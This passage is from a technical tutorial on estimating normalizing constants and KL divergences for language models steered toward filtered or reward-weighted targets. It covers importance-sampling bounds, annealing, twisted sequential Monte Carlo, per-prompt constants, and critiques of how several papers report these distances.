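Rearranging the earlier formulas for reverse and forward KL gives

average over π of log(P/π) = log Z − KL(π‖p)

average over p of log(P/π) = log Z + KL(p‖π)

Neither divergence can be negative, so the model's average is a lower bound on log Z and the target's average is an upper bound. In the four-output example, the bounds are −2.99 and 0.46, and log Z is −2.30. The lower bound is off by the reverse KL, 0.685 nats, and the upper bound by the forward KL, 2.76 nats.

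The distance between the bounds, 3.45 nats, is the sum of the two divergences, called the symmetrized KL divergence. Computing it does not require Z. With 1,000 texts from the model and 1,000 exact texts from the target, its standard error is about 0.11 nats. If the sum is small, both divergences are small, so anyone with enough exact target texts can use it to confirm a good fit.

### Bounds from K texts

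Estimating either divergence separately still requires log Z, and bounds 3.45 nats apart are too wide. Averaging K weights inside the logarithm narrows them. The lower bound uses log Ẑ computed as usual from K texts drawn from the proposal. The upper bound uses log Ẑ computed from K − 1 texts drawn from the proposal and one exact text from the target. Zhao and colleagues show that the mean of log Ẑ is below log Z in the first case and above it in the second.

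To see why, treat the whole set of K texts as a single object. If the exact text is equally likely to be in any of the K positions, the probability of a mixed set is

(1/K) · Σⱼ p(xⱼ) · [product of q(xᵢ) over all i ≠ j]

= [product of all q(xᵢ)] · (1/K) · Σⱼ p(xⱼ)/q(xⱼ)

= [probability of the set under q alone] · Ẑ/Z

So Ẑ is the importance weight of the set, and the argument for one text also applies to the set. The lower bound is off by the KL divergence from unmixed to mixed sets, and the upper bound by the divergence in the opposite direction. As K grows, Ẑ/Z approaches 1 and the two kinds of set become indistinguishable, so both errors shrink to zero. For large K, each error is about χ²(p‖q)/(2K).

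With the fine-tuned model as the proposal, the bounds in the example are:

| K | Mean lower bound | Mean upper bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.99 | 0.46 | 3.45 |
| 10 | −2.95 | −0.66 | 2.28 |
| 100 | −2.76 | −1.65 | 1.11 |
| 1,000 | −2.42 | −2.19 | 0.24 |
| 10,000 | −2.32 | −2.29 | 0.02 |

Bounds on log Z directly give bounds on the distances. At K = 1,000, the reverse KL of the fine-tuned model lies between 0.57 and 0.80 nats and the forward KL between 2.64 and 2.88 nats, assuming the other averages are exact.

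A sampler can draw K texts from the proposal and return one of them with probability proportional to its weight. Zhao and colleagues point out that the symmetrized KL divergence between this sampler's output and the target cannot exceed the gap. At K = 1,000, the sampler returns output 4 about 37% of the time, compared with 50% under the target. Its symmetrized divergence from the target is 0.07 nats, well below the gap of 0.24. A small gap does not mean that the fine-tuned model itself fits well, because increasing K can shrink the gap without changing the model's own divergences from the target.

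### When the bounds agree on a wrong value

These bounds hold for averages over many runs, so a single run can violate them. Suppose we compute each estimate once, with K = 100. The lower estimate is −2.99 in nine runs out of ten, because the draws miss output 4. The upper estimate is also −2.99 in 45% of runs, because the exact text is output 2 or 3 half the time and the other 99 draws usually miss output 4 too. In about two evaluations out of five, both estimates equal −2.99 and the constant seems to be 0.05, half its true value.

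Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015) show in *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* that the chance of the upper estimate falling b or more nats below log Z is at most exp(−b). The same limit applies to overestimates from ordinary importance sampling. They conclude that if the upper and lower estimates agree to within about 1 nat, the result is very unlikely to be wrong by more than a few nats. An error of that size rarely matters for comparing statistical models, which was their purpose, but it matters a great deal for a fine-tuned model, because losing half of the target's probability mass changes log Z by only 0.69 nats (ln 2).

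The remedy is to repeat the upper estimate with different exact texts. If the proposal misses half of the target, 20 exact texts will all fall in the half it covers about once in a million evaluations. If it misses only a tenth of the target, all 20 will miss that region 12% of the time, but leaving it out lowers log Z by only 0.11 nats.

### Where exact target texts come from

Rejection sampling from the base model, described earlier, produces exact samples from the target for filters and for rewards with a known maximum, and its acceptance rate estimates Z. After 2,000 acceptances, the relative standard error is at most about 2%, so a two-sided bound adds little except as a check. The bound is more useful when acceptances are so rare that only a few can be collected. The number of draws needed to get one accepted text estimates log Z with a standard deviation of about 1.3 nats, but the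 text itself can give a much tighter upper bound if the proposal is good.

Grosse and colleagues avoid rejection by using simulated data. They wanted to compute the probability of a dataset under a statistical model with unknown parameters, which is a sum over all parameter values and has the same form as Z. They draw parameters from the model's prior distribution, then draw data given those parameters. Drawing the data first and then the parameters from their distribution given the data would produce pairs with the same joint distribution. The parameters that generated the data are therefore an exact sample from the target, which is the distribution of parameters given that data.

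The infilling task in Zhao and colleagues' experiments works the same way, since the base model writes a text and its ending together. So does any target defined by a label, if one draws a text from the base model and then draws its label from the classifier's probabilities. Each simulated condition comes with one exact sample from its target, but one can't choose the condition. If the classifier calls one text in a million toxic, waiting for a simulated "toxic" label is rejection sampling and takes about a million draws on average. A simulated ending is also typical of the base model, and an ending written by a person may be much harder to fit. Grosse and colleagues knew of no way to get accurate upper bounds for real data, and regarded accuracy on simulated data as a rough guide without a guarantee.

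They also explain why upper bounds are harder. Finding texts with a high total score is enough to show that Z is large, but showing that Z is no larger requires ruling out further texts elsewhere. Without an exact sample, only the lower bound is available, and it may be far too low. Using an approximate sample instead does not solve this. In the example, a text chosen by weight from 100 draws of the fine-tuned model is output 2 or 3 about nine times in ten, and then the supposed upper bound usually repeats the lower bound's error.

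If many exact texts are available, the reciprocal weights give another estimate. The average of π(x)/P(x) over texts from the target is s/Z, where s is the fraction of the model's outputs that the target can produce. In the example, s is 1 and the reciprocal weights are about 20, 20 and 0.02 for outputs 2, 3 and 4. Their average over texts from the target is 10, or 1/Z. A hundred exact texts are enough to estimate this to within 10%, whereas ordinary weights require 25,000 draws from the fine-tuned model. The reciprocal estimate works here because the model is narrower than the target. In Bayesian statistics it is called the harmonic mean estimator and has a bad reputation, because the distribution in the numerator, the prior, is usually far broader than the target. Using the base model in the numerator causes the same problem when the target is the base model restricted by a filter. In that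 case s equals Z, so the average is always 1 and can't be used to estimate Z.

### Annealing through intermediate distributions

Exact texts supply the upper bound, but the gap closes slowly if the proposal is far from the target. Annealing replaces one large step between the two distributions with many small ones. The usual choice is the geometric path,

f_t(x) = q(x)^(1−t) · P(x)^t, with t rising from 0 to 1

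One estimates the ratio of each constant to the one before it and multiplies the ratios.

In the example, adding a single intermediate step reduces the number of draws needed to estimate Z to within 10% from 25,000 to about 1,700, split equally between the two steps. Output 4 has a probability of 0.1% under the fine-tuned model, 3.1% under the distribution halfway to the target, and 50% under the target. The chi-squared divergences of the two steps are 0.9 and 7.4, compared with 249 for the direct jump. The figure of 1,700 assumes that we can draw from the halfway distribution, but as with the target, we can score outputs under it and can't sample from it.

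Annealed importance sampling avoids this with Markov chain moves. It starts with a text drawn from the proposal. At each step along the path, it multiplies the text's weight by f_t(x)/f_{t−1}(x), then changes the text with a random move that leaves the current distribution unchanged. The final weight is an unbiased estimate of Z even if there are too few moves to make the final text independent of the starting one. Bidirectional Monte Carlo, introduced by Grosse and colleagues, also runs the procedure backwards from an exact target sample. The backward run gives an unbiased estimate of 1/Z, and so an upper bound on log Z.

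Chehab, Hyvärinen and Risteski (2023), in *Provable benefits of annealing for estimating normalizing constants*, prove bounds on the error with and without annealing. They study exponential families, whose distributions have the form exp(θ·t(x)) divided by a constant, where θ holds the parameters and t(x) lists features of x. If the proposal and target are a distance d apart in θ, the mean squared error of log Ẑ grows at least exponentially in d² with a single jump, but at most in proportion to d² with the geometric path and ever smaller steps. For two Gaussians of unit variance whose means are 10 apart, the error is at least about 1,000,000/N for a single jump and at most 100/N for annealing. They prove the single-jump bound for noise-contrastive estimation, which learns to distinguish draws from the two distributions. The bound also applies to importance sampling, because noise-contrastive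 estimation has the lowest error in a family of estimators that includes both.

The choice of path also affects the error. Chehab and colleagues show that with a plain weighted average of the proposal and the unnormalized target, the error is generally exponential again. A rescaled version avoids this but requires knowing Z, so they suggest estimating Z roughly first.

All of these results assume a very large number of independent, exact draws from every intermediate distribution. This is the main obstacle for text, because Markov chains that edit texts can get stuck, as Eikema and colleagues found. The geometric path also doesn't help with a hard filter when the base model is the proposal. A failing text has a score of zero, and zero to any positive power is zero, so the path reaches the target at its first step.

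### Building texts in stages

Sequential Monte Carlo uses a different series of intermediate problems, which suits autoregressive models better. It starts with short pieces of text and lengthens them one token at a time. Each stage t has a function ψ_t that scores partial texts of t tokens, with ψ₀ = 1. At the final length T, ψ_T is the actual factor in the target, such as the filter b(x). The method keeps K partial texts and repeats three steps:

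1. Extend each partial text by one token drawn from a proposal q.
2. Give each partial text the weight [a(xₜ | earlier tokens)/q(xₜ | earlier tokens)] · ψ_t/ψ_{t−1}.
3. Draw K partial texts from the current ones, with replacement and in proportion to their weights.

The third step, called resampling, drops unpromising texts and copies promising ones. There is no need to resample after the last token. The average weight at each stage estimates the ratio of that stage's constant to the previous one. Multiplying the averages over all T stages gives

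Ẑ = (average weight at stage 1) · (average weight at stage 2) · … · (average weight at stage T)

This Ẑ is unbiased for any intermediate functions that never give zero to a partial text that could lead to a text with a positive score. Zhao and colleagues prove this by treating the entire run, including all its tokens and resampling choices, as one draw from a proposal, with Ẑ as the draw's importance weight. Without resampling, the method is ordinary importance sampling on whole texts.

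Suppose a filter requires all 20 tokens in a text to belong to a permitted set, and the base model chooses a permitted token half the time. About one text in a million passes. Estimating Z to within 10% by sampling whole texts from the base model takes about 100 million texts. Sequential Monte Carlo can drop each text at its first forbidden token and continue from copies of the others. Each stage then estimates a probability of one half, and the relative variance of the product is about 20/K, so 2,000 partial texts are enough for the same accuracy.

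The upper bound again uses a text drawn exactly from the target. One position always holds the beginning of that text and survives every resampling step, while the other K − 1 partial texts develop as usual and can also become copies of it. The mean of log Ẑ over these runs is above log Z. This upper bound needs no Markov chain moves, and Zhao and colleagues believe it is new.

### Learning which beginnings are promising

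Most filters and rewards are harder to use in stages because they score only finished texts. The intermediate functions, which statisticians call twist functions, then have to predict the final score. The best twist for a partial text is the average final factor over the base model's possible completions. For a filter, this is the probability that the completed text will pass.

The four outputs are again AA, AB, BA and BB. The base model starts with A 93% of the time, but only 0.03/0.93, or 3.2%, of those texts pass. Every text starting with B passes. The best twists are therefore 0.032 for A and 1 for B. Multiplying them by the base probabilities gives 0.03 and 0.07, which normalize to 30% and 70%, the target's shares of texts starting with A and B.

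One can also use the twists in the proposal, drawing each token with probability proportional to the base model's probability times the twist. This only requires a sum over the vocabulary at each position. With perfect twists, this proposal is the target itself, and a single draw gives Z = 0.10 exactly. Resampling with perfect twists but drawing tokens from the base model is much less effective. It correctly keeps about 30% of the texts that start with A, but 97% of the kept texts then fail on their second token. Estimating Z to within 10% this way would take about 1,500 texts, while ordinary importance sampling from the base model would take 900. Resampling helps by spreading a rare requirement over many tokens, and two tokens are too few for that.

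Computing the best twists exactly would require a sum over all possible completions, so we have to design them by hand or learn them. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026), which steers small language models towards chosen grammatical constructions, describes a hand-designed twist that rewards partial sentences containing words typical of the construction. A poor twist makes the estimate noisier but doesn't change the target.

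Zhao and colleagues train a neural network to produce the twists. For beginnings of each length, their method, contrastive twist learning, minimizes the forward KL divergence from the distribution of target-text beginnings to the distribution defined by the base model and the twist. Each update raises the twist on beginnings of target texts and lowers it on beginnings that the current twist weights too heavily. If exact target texts are too hard to obtain, the method uses weighted samples instead. They chose forward KL to make the sampler less likely to drop a beginning that leads to good texts. A twist that wrongly gave B a value close to zero would eliminate output 4 after one token, and most runs would underestimate Z.

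A network trained only as a proposal can't replace a twist. A proposal depends on the relative values of possible next tokens after the same beginning, so multiplying all of those values by 1,000 doesn't change it. But the same factor would badly distort resampling, which compares different beginnings. Zhao and colleagues found that resampling with values learned for a proposal could give worse bounds than not resampling.

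### Measurements on small language models

Their first experiment tested the bounds on the rare event described earlier, stories that a classifier rates as more than 99% likely to be toxic. The base model was the 33-million-parameter TinyStories model, and the texts were 10-token continuations of "Once upon a time, there was a". They trained a small twist network on top of the frozen base model for 5,000 updates. For each method and each value of K, they averaged 20 runs, with a different randomly chosen exact text for each upper bound.

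Failing texts received a score factor of 10⁻¹⁶ instead of 0 to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, because base-model importance sampling generally drew no qualifying text. When no text qualified, the lower bound was therefore near −36. Since finding an exact text could take hundreds of thousands of draws, the true log Z was probably around −12 or −13, so the lower bound was more than 20 nats too low. The upper bound from base-model draws is also uninformative when qualifying texts are this rare. The exact text has a weight of 1 and the other draws nearly always have weights close to 0, so the estimate is about −log K whatever the value of Z, until K is large enough for the other draws to include qualifying texts.

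When tokens were sampled from the base model and the learned twists were used only for resampling, the bounds eventually met as K increased. When the twists also guided the choice of tokens, the bounds met at a K orders of magnitude smaller. Resampling then made no visible difference, so the benefit came from the better proposal, and ordinary importance sampling with that proposal was enough.

The other experiments used the bounds to compare six ways of steering a model. Four learned twists and drew tokens with them: contrastive twist learning, a method from reinforcement learning called soft Q-learning, and two methods based on classification, SIXO and FUDGE. The other two were PPO and distributional policy gradient training. All six trained a network whose output modifies the base model's next-token probabilities. The tasks were:

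- toxic stories of 20 tokens from TinyStories, with each text's score weighted by the classifier's probability of toxicity
- 10-token continuations of "I bought this" from GPT-2 Medium, weighted by the probability that they belong to a one-star review
- the 15-token infilling task described earlier, also with TinyStories

Each cell gives the reverse KL and then the forward KL, in nats:

| Method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Infilling |
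|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twist learning | 1.11 / 1.07 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 23.93 / 8.87 |
| Soft Q-learning | 1.52 / 1.42 | 0.94 / 0.81 | 31.35 / 14.96 |
| SIXO | 1.71 / 1.98 | 0.73 / 0.59 | 20.34 / 7.43 |
| FUDGE | 3.24 / 2.00 | 1.01 / 0.77 | 60.93 / 19.85 |
| Distributional policy gradient | 1.09 / 1.12 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 13.27 / 4.90 |
| PPO | 0.98 / 1.32 | 1.04 / 0.87 | 19.37 / 14.07 |

For stories and reviews, they estimated log Z with K = 500 draws from the learned proposals and took the midpoint between the upper and lower bounds. They then used the median of these midpoints over all methods and training runs as a common value, so an error in it would not change the rankings within each direction. They estimated the remaining averages from 2,000 model texts and 2,000 exact target texts. Collecting the exact toxic texts took several hours, and the acceptance rate would have given log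 Z to within about 0.02 nats, providing an independent check on the bounds.

On toxic stories, contrastive twist learning has the lowest forward KL, slightly below distributional training, and PPO has the lowest reverse KL. Both differences are larger than the reported uncertainty from five training runs. On reviews, PPO has the highest reverse KL, but that ranking is less certain because its results varied a lot between runs, with an uncertainty of 0.31 nats on reverse KL.

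On infilling, distributional training was clearly the best in both directions. It could learn from exact target texts, which PPO does not use. The constant is harder to estimate here because each ending has its own. Zhao and colleagues estimated it for 1,000 endings, using 500 draws from the distributional model for each, and describe the bounds as relatively tight. The model's forward KL of 4.9 nats suggests that at least exp(4.9), or about 130, draws are needed, so 500 is plausible for a typical ending but may be too few for the hardest. By the same rule, PPO's 14.1 nats would require more than a million draws, so sharing the best model's estimate was essential. The pattern was the same in an easier version with two tokens to write and one given, where forward KL was 0.14 nats for distributional training and 1.09 for PPO.

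A separate comparison measured how much exact samples help training. On toxic stories, distributional training reached a forward KL of 1.50 nats with exact samples and 2.48 with the same number of weighted samples. On reviews, the figures were 0.58 and 0.69. Exact samples improved contrastive twist learning on stories but not on reviews. These results exclude the hours of rejection sampling needed to produce the exact samples.

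They also had no upper bound for the target that raises the toxicity probability to the tenth power, because they had no exact samples from it. Rejection sampling would still be valid there, since the tenth power of a probability cannot exceed 1, but it would accept far fewer texts. Instead of a divergence, they show a coherent story about a girl whose thumb gets stuck in her shoe. The classifier rated it about 88% likely to be toxic, but one story cannot show how much of the target the sampler misses.

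### Later uses

These experiments used small models, and they generated at most 20 tokens wherever they measured a divergence. Several later papers apply the same methods to generation and training. *Improving Constrained Language Generation via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) uses contrastive twist learning and twist-guided proposals to generate text under constraints. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) reuses the learned twists and proposals in work on making bad outputs rarer.

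*When are likely answers right?* (2026) applies the framework to power sampling, where the target is the base model's own probability raised to a power. It also lists three ways one practical sampler differs from the exact method: it estimates the best twist from random completions, considers only the k most probable candidates, and works on blocks of tokens instead of the full sequence. These shortcuts may do little harm to answer quality. For measurement, restricting the candidates is the most serious because, like top-p decoding, it leaves texts out of the estimated constant.

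## A separate constant for every prompt

A language model that answers prompts has a different distribution over texts for each prompt c. Each prompt therefore has its own target and its own constant:

p_c(x) = P_c(x)/Z_c, where P_c(x) = a(x | c) · b(x, c) and Z_c = Σₓ P_c(x)

The usual measure of fit is an average over prompts, such as the average KL(p_c‖π), where π is the fine-tuned model's distribution for the same prompt.

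One could avoid separate constants by treating each prompt and its answer as a single text. The constant would then be the average of Z_c, but the target would also change. Suppose two prompts are equally common, and the base model passes the filter 10% of the time on one and 0.1% of the time on the other. The combined target gives the first prompt 99% of its probability, so errors on the second hardly count. The distance also changes, from 4.6 nats (the average of −log Z_c) to 3.0 nats (−log of the average constant).

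Estimating a separate constant for every prompt divides the sampling budget among the prompts. In the four-output example, 320,000 draws from the fine-tuned model are enough to estimate Z to within about 3%. If the same budget were split among 5,000 prompts, all with these same four outputs, each prompt would get 64 draws, and 94% of the prompts would have no draw of output 4. The estimated reverse KL, averaged over all prompts, would be about 0.17 nats with a standard error of 0.01, but the true value is 0.685. Averaging makes the standard error small because random errors on different prompts cancel, but it does not reduce the downward bias of log Ẑ, which affects every prompt.

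### Translation, summarization and code

*Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting* (Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues, 2022) extended distributional policy gradient training to models that take prompts. At each step, the method draws 32 prompts, then 32 or 64 answers to each from the current model. It estimates each prompt's Z_c by averaging the weights P_c(x)/π(x | c) over that prompt's answers, and divides each weight by Ẑ_c + ε before updating the model. The small number ε prevents division by zero.

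The division gives every prompt with a passing answer about the same total weight, however rare such answers are. A prompt with no passing answer has no effect on the update, because all its weights are zero.

They tested the method on four filters, with 5,000 prompts for training and 5,000 for testing in each task:

| Task | Base model | Filter | Change after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | T5-small | Number words such as "two" become digits | Pass rate from 0.6% to about 70% |
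| News summaries | T5-small | At least four named entities, all found in the article | More entities, and more accurate ones |
| Python functions | GPT-Neo, 125 million parameters | The function compiles | Pass rate from about 40% to about 65% |
| Python functions | GPT-Neo, 125 million parameters | No violations of the PEP 8 style guide | Fewer violations per function |

When trained for the pass rate alone, the translation model learned to fill its sentences with strings of digits, which pass the filter but ruin the translation. A KL penalty prevented this, but the model then hardly learned to use digits at all.

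One test sentence, which begins "A particularly thorny question, and one that has been cause for most debate", shows how much the constants can differ between prompts. The filter requires the digit 1 because the sentence contains the word "one", but a good French translation would not contain a digit there. The only model that passed wrote a long string of digits. Z_c for this sentence is probably close to zero, so its target consists of strange translations that the base model would almost never produce.

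Korbak and colleagues also trained a version with a single constant for all prompts. Each prompt's influence on training is then proportional to its Z_c, so prompts that the base model already handles well dominate. On summaries, this version was less stable, and its estimated forward KL began to rise after about 500 of the 1,000 epochs, whereas the estimate kept falling with separate constants. On code, the two versions differed much less.

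Their explanation is that Z_c varies less between prompts for code, relative to its average. If pass rates average m, their standard deviation is at most √((1 − m)/m) times that average. That limit is 1.2 times the average when 40% of answers pass, as with compiling code, and 13 times when 0.6% pass, as with translation. A single constant can therefore be a much worse approximation when few answers pass.

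### Problems with the published distances

The forward KL estimates in these experiments use the same draws for Z_c and for the average log-ratio. With M answers per prompt, the estimate for one prompt reduces to

[Ẑ_c/(Ẑ_c + ε)] · (log M − entropy of the normalized weights)

If the evaluation used 32 answers per prompt, as training did for translation, no prompt could contribute more than 3.5 nats. But at a pass rate of 0.6%, the base model is on average at least 5.1 nats from its translation targets.

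Prompts without a passing answer cause a larger error. At a pass rate of 0.6%, at least 82% of prompts have no passing answer among 32 sampled answers. The formula is undefined for these prompts, and code that skips the zero weights returns a distance of zero, the value for a perfect fit. With these zeros included, the base model's estimated distance would be about 0.6 nats if all prompts had the same pass rate.

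The added ε can also hide a bad fit. If a model passes the filter by producing strings of digits, its texts are extremely improbable under the base model. Their weights can be far below ε, which biases the estimated distance towards zero.

Korbak and colleagues report that their method almost halved the forward KL for translation. The pass rates, translation scores and printed samples support their ranking of the methods, but the size of the distances is doubtful unless they used far more answers per prompt for evaluation.

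Their appendix also misstates the distance from the base model, giving KL(π‖a) as the average of π(x | c)/a(x | c), without a logarithm. This average is 1 for two identical models, whose divergence is 0, and about 20 for the fine-tuned model in the four-output example, whose divergence is 2.99 nats. The omission is probably a misprint, because the ratio for a string of digits would be astronomically large, but code based on the appendix needs the logarithm. One line of the forward-KL derivation also drops a factor of 1/Z_c, which the next line restores.

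### When no sampled answer is correct

For a correctness filter, such as a proof checker, Z_c is the base model's pass rate on a given problem. Kruszewski and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Of the 200 problems they held out for testing, the base model solved 55.3% on a typical single attempt but failed all 256 attempts on 27.

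If the base model fails all 256 attempts at a problem, its pass rate could still be anything up to about 1.2%, so the distance −log Z_c could be 4.4 nats or far more. If the base model can never produce a correct proof, every score is zero and the target does not exist.

This problem is easy to ignore in training. Kruszewski and colleagues set a minimum of 0.0001 for the estimated constant to avoid division by zero. If all sampled answers fail, they get the same reward, so subtracting the average reward leaves zero and the model learns nothing from them.

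A reported distance has no such neutral choice. With the minimum of 0.0001, each of the 27 problems adds 9.2 nats to the total, which raises the average of −log Z_c over all 200 problems by 1.24 nats. With a minimum of 0.000001, the increase is 1.87 nats. Leaving the 27 problems out avoids the arbitrary number but restricts the result to problems the base model can solve. Reporting the number of unsolved problems alongside the average over the rest is clearer.

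More draws may settle some of these cases. A fine-tuned model that finds a correct proof may also help, because the base model's probability of that proof is a lower bound on Z_c. For a long proof, though, the bound can be far too low to be useful.

### Four samples against 128

Kruszewski and colleagues also tested whether a more accurate constant improves training. They normally estimated it from the four answers sampled for each problem during training, but in a second version they estimated it beforehand from 128 base-model answers. The more accurate constants gave no clear advantage, so the researchers kept the four-sample version, which needs no extra computation.

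The two estimates differ greatly in accuracy. This table applies at the start of training, when the trained model is still the base model:

| True Z_c | Relative standard error, 4 answers | Relative standard error, 128 answers | Chance that no answer passes, 4 answers | Chance that no answer passes, 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 9% | 6% | almost 0 |
| 0.05 | 218% | 39% | 81% | 0.1% |
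| 0.005 | 705% | 125% | 98% | 53% |

Several features of the method make training insensitive to these errors. The reward for an answer is

[p_c(x)/π(x | c)]^(1−α) − 1, with a maximum of 10

where α = 0 corresponds to forward KL and values of α near 1 approach reverse KL. At α = 0.999, an error of a factor of 100 in Z_c changes the bracketed term by only 0.5%. At α = 0.25, the same error changes it by a factor of 32, so the constant matters much more.

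Using the same four answers to estimate Z_c and to train also prevents one rare answer from dominating an update. The estimated ratio p_c/π is an answer's weight divided by the average of the four weights, so it can never exceed 4. This limit can cause a large error. On a problem with a true Z_c of 0.005, the ratio for a correct answer should be about 200 at the start of training, but the estimate is at most 4. With precomputed constants, the cap of 10 keeps a rare answer from dominating.

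The model trained with α = 0.999 solved 71.7% of problems on a single attempt and 81.5% within 256 attempts, while the model trained with α = 0.25 solved 62.0% and 88.5%. That 88.5% was the highest 256-attempt result of all the methods tested, but it represents only four more problems than the base model solved (86.5%).

The comparison between 4 and 128 samples concerns such solve rates, not the accuracy of Z_c. Four samples are clearly too few to estimate Z_c accurately for hard problems.

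### Rewards with a Gaussian distribution

With a numerical reward, Z_c is the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's answers. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) points out that this average depends only on the distribution of the rewards, so two prompts with the same reward distribution have the same constant, even if their answers are very different.

If the rewards are Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

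Z_c = exp(μ/β + σ²/(2β²))

The mean square of the weights is the average of exp(2r/β). Replacing 1/β with 2/β in the formula gives exp(2μ/β + 2σ²/β²). Dividing by Z_c² leaves exp(σ²/β²), so the relative variance of one weight is exp(σ²/β²) − 1. For n draws from the base model,

standard deviation of log Ẑ_c ≈ √((exp(σ²/β²) − 1)/n)

Only the ratio σ/β matters, and the error grows extremely fast with it:

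| σ/β | Formula | With 64 draws | Draws needed for 0.1 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.31/√n | 0.16 | 170 |
| 2 | 7.3/√n | 0.9 | 5,400 |
| 3 | 90/√n | 11 | 810,000 |

The formula assumes that the relative error of Ẑ_c is small, so the value of 11 only shows that 64 draws are far too few. At σ/β = 3, log Ẑ_c from 64 draws is about 0.9 nats too low on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.9 nats. It is too low because the sample usually lacks the highest rewards, which contribute most of Z_c.

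Small values of β are common in practice. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate takes about 10⁴⁰ samples when σ = 1 and β = 0.1. The exact number depends on the error one accepts, but the task is infeasible at any acceptable error. Under the target, a typical answer has a reward ten standard deviations above the base model's average, and the base model produces an answer that good about once in 10²³ draws.

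Real rewards are not exactly Gaussian, and most have a maximum, which limits the largest weight. But a sample of ordinary answers provides little information about the shape of the extreme upper tail, so the calculation is mainly useful as a warning about small β.

### Rewards with a known constant

Several post-training methods avoid the constant. Direct preference optimization, for instance, compares two answers to the same prompt, so log Z_c cancels. Matrenok and colleagues wanted to train on single answers, where the constant doesn't cancel, so they changed the reward so that its constant is known.

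They replace the reward of an answer with its quantile, the share of the base model's answers to the same prompt that score no higher. If the original reward is continuous, the quantiles of the base model's own answers are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, whatever the prompt. Every prompt then has the same constant:

Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β · (exp(1/β) − 1)

For β = 0.1, Z is about 2,200 and β · log Z is 0.77. Training starts from the base model and raises the probability of answers with a quantile above 0.77, which are the best 23% of the base model's answers.

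The quantiles must still be estimated from samples. With n reference answers, the standard deviation of an estimated quantile is at most 0.5/√n, which is far smaller than the error in estimating log Z_c in the Gaussian case. Matrenok and colleagues used between 1 and 20 reference answers per prompt. On programming problems, their method raised an eight-billion-parameter model's average share of passed tests from 20.9% to 32.7%, compared with 30.2% for direct preference optimization.

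Quantile rewards also make reverse KL cheap to measure. Let v be the chance that the fine-tuned model's answer scores at least as high as a base-model answer to the same prompt. This chance is the fine-tuned model's average quantile, so

KL(π‖p) = KL(π‖a) − v/β + log[β · (exp(1/β) − 1)]

Each term is exact or a plain average, so one answer from each model per prompt gives an unbiased estimate. Suppose β is 0.1, and the fine-tuned model wins 85% of comparisons and has an average distance of 2 nats from the base model. The reverse KL is then 2 − 8.5 + 7.7 = 1.2 nats. With 5,000 prompts, the error in the win rate adds about 0.05 nats of uncertainty.

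This is the distance to the quantile target, which differs from the target for the original reward. Quantiles keep the order of the answers but discard how much better one is than another. Applying another function to the quantile can restore some of the original shape, and the constant is still a simple integral. For example, turning the quantiles into standard Gaussian rewards gives Z = exp(1/(2β²)).

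The method does not remove the constant for pass-or-fail rewards. If the pass rate is z, a correct answer has quantile 1 and an incorrect one has quantile 1 − z, so the constant still depends on the unknown pass rate.

### The mean reward in place of log Z

The Kimi K1.5 and K2 language models were trained with a cruder approximation that replaces log Z_c with the mean reward divided by β. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) analyses how this affects training. In these methods, the model at the start of each round is the base model for that round's target.

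The mean reward divided by β is at most log Z_c, and the difference is exactly KL(a‖p_c). The two are close when β is large. Suppose β is 0.1 and passing the filter in the four-output example earns a reward of 1. The mean reward is 0.10, so the approximation is 0.10/0.1 = 1.0, while the true log Z is 7.7.

With a constant this low, the target probabilities sum to about 800 instead of 1. No model can match them all, so training finds the closest compromise in squared log-probability. Xu and colleagues prove that an ideal model reaches the same result by maximizing

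average reward − β · KL(π‖a) − [λ/(2β)] · χ²(π‖a)

where λ depends on the rewards and makes the probabilities sum to 1. The wrong constant therefore acts as an extra penalty on large changes in probability. For pass-or-fail rewards with pass rate z, the factor λ/(2β) approaches z(1 − z)/2 as β shrinks, so the penalty remains even when the KL penalty almost disappears.

In the example, one ideal round with the true constant would raise the pass rate from 10% to 99.96%. Using the mean reward instead would raise it to about 75%. The approximation is therefore a poor estimate of log Z, but it makes training more cautious.

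The mean reward is also less sensitive to small samples. Suppose training draws eight answers to a prompt and estimates the constant for each answer from the other seven. When the pass rate is 10%, all seven fail 48% of the time, and the training target then leaves an incorrect answer's probability unchanged. If one of the seven passes, the target lowers the incorrect answer's log-probability by 8.1 nats. With the mean reward, the reductions are 0 and 1.4 nats. Xu and colleagues report that on mathematical reasoning, this method was more stable and performed better than GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning.

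### Learned constants

A network can also predict log Z_c from the prompt, as in FlowRL. The network shares information between prompts, so a new prompt needs no samples of its own. But minimizing the squared-error loss in such methods gives the true constant only once the model matches its target. If the answers come from the current model, the value of log Z_c that minimizes this loss is the average log-weight, which equals the true log Z_c minus KL(π‖p_c). Putting this value into the formula for reverse KL gives zero, however badly the model fits.

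In the four-output example, the learned value for the filter target would be −2.99 instead of −2.30. The difference of 0.69 is the reverse KL we wanted to measure. Matrenok and colleagues describe an earlier method, DRO, that also learns the constant jointly with the model, but from a fixed dataset. Its constant tends towards the average log-weight over that dataset, which can be too high or too low.

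### From training to a reported distance

All of these approximations can train a model well, because training mostly depends on how answers to the same prompt compare. A distance includes the whole error in log Z_c. The table shows the reverse KL that each approximation gives for the example's fine-tuned model, with a reward of 1 for passing and β = 0.1:

| Source of the constant | log Z | Reverse KL |
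|---|---|---|
| Exact sum | 7.70 | 0.69 |
| Four base-model draws, none passing (66% of samples) | 0 | −7.01 |
| Four base-model draws, one passing (29%) | 8.61 | 1.60 |
| Mean reward divided by β | 1.00 | −6.01 |
| Constant learned from the model's own draws | 7.01 | 0 |

Of the wrong values, only 1.60 and 0 could pass for real distances.

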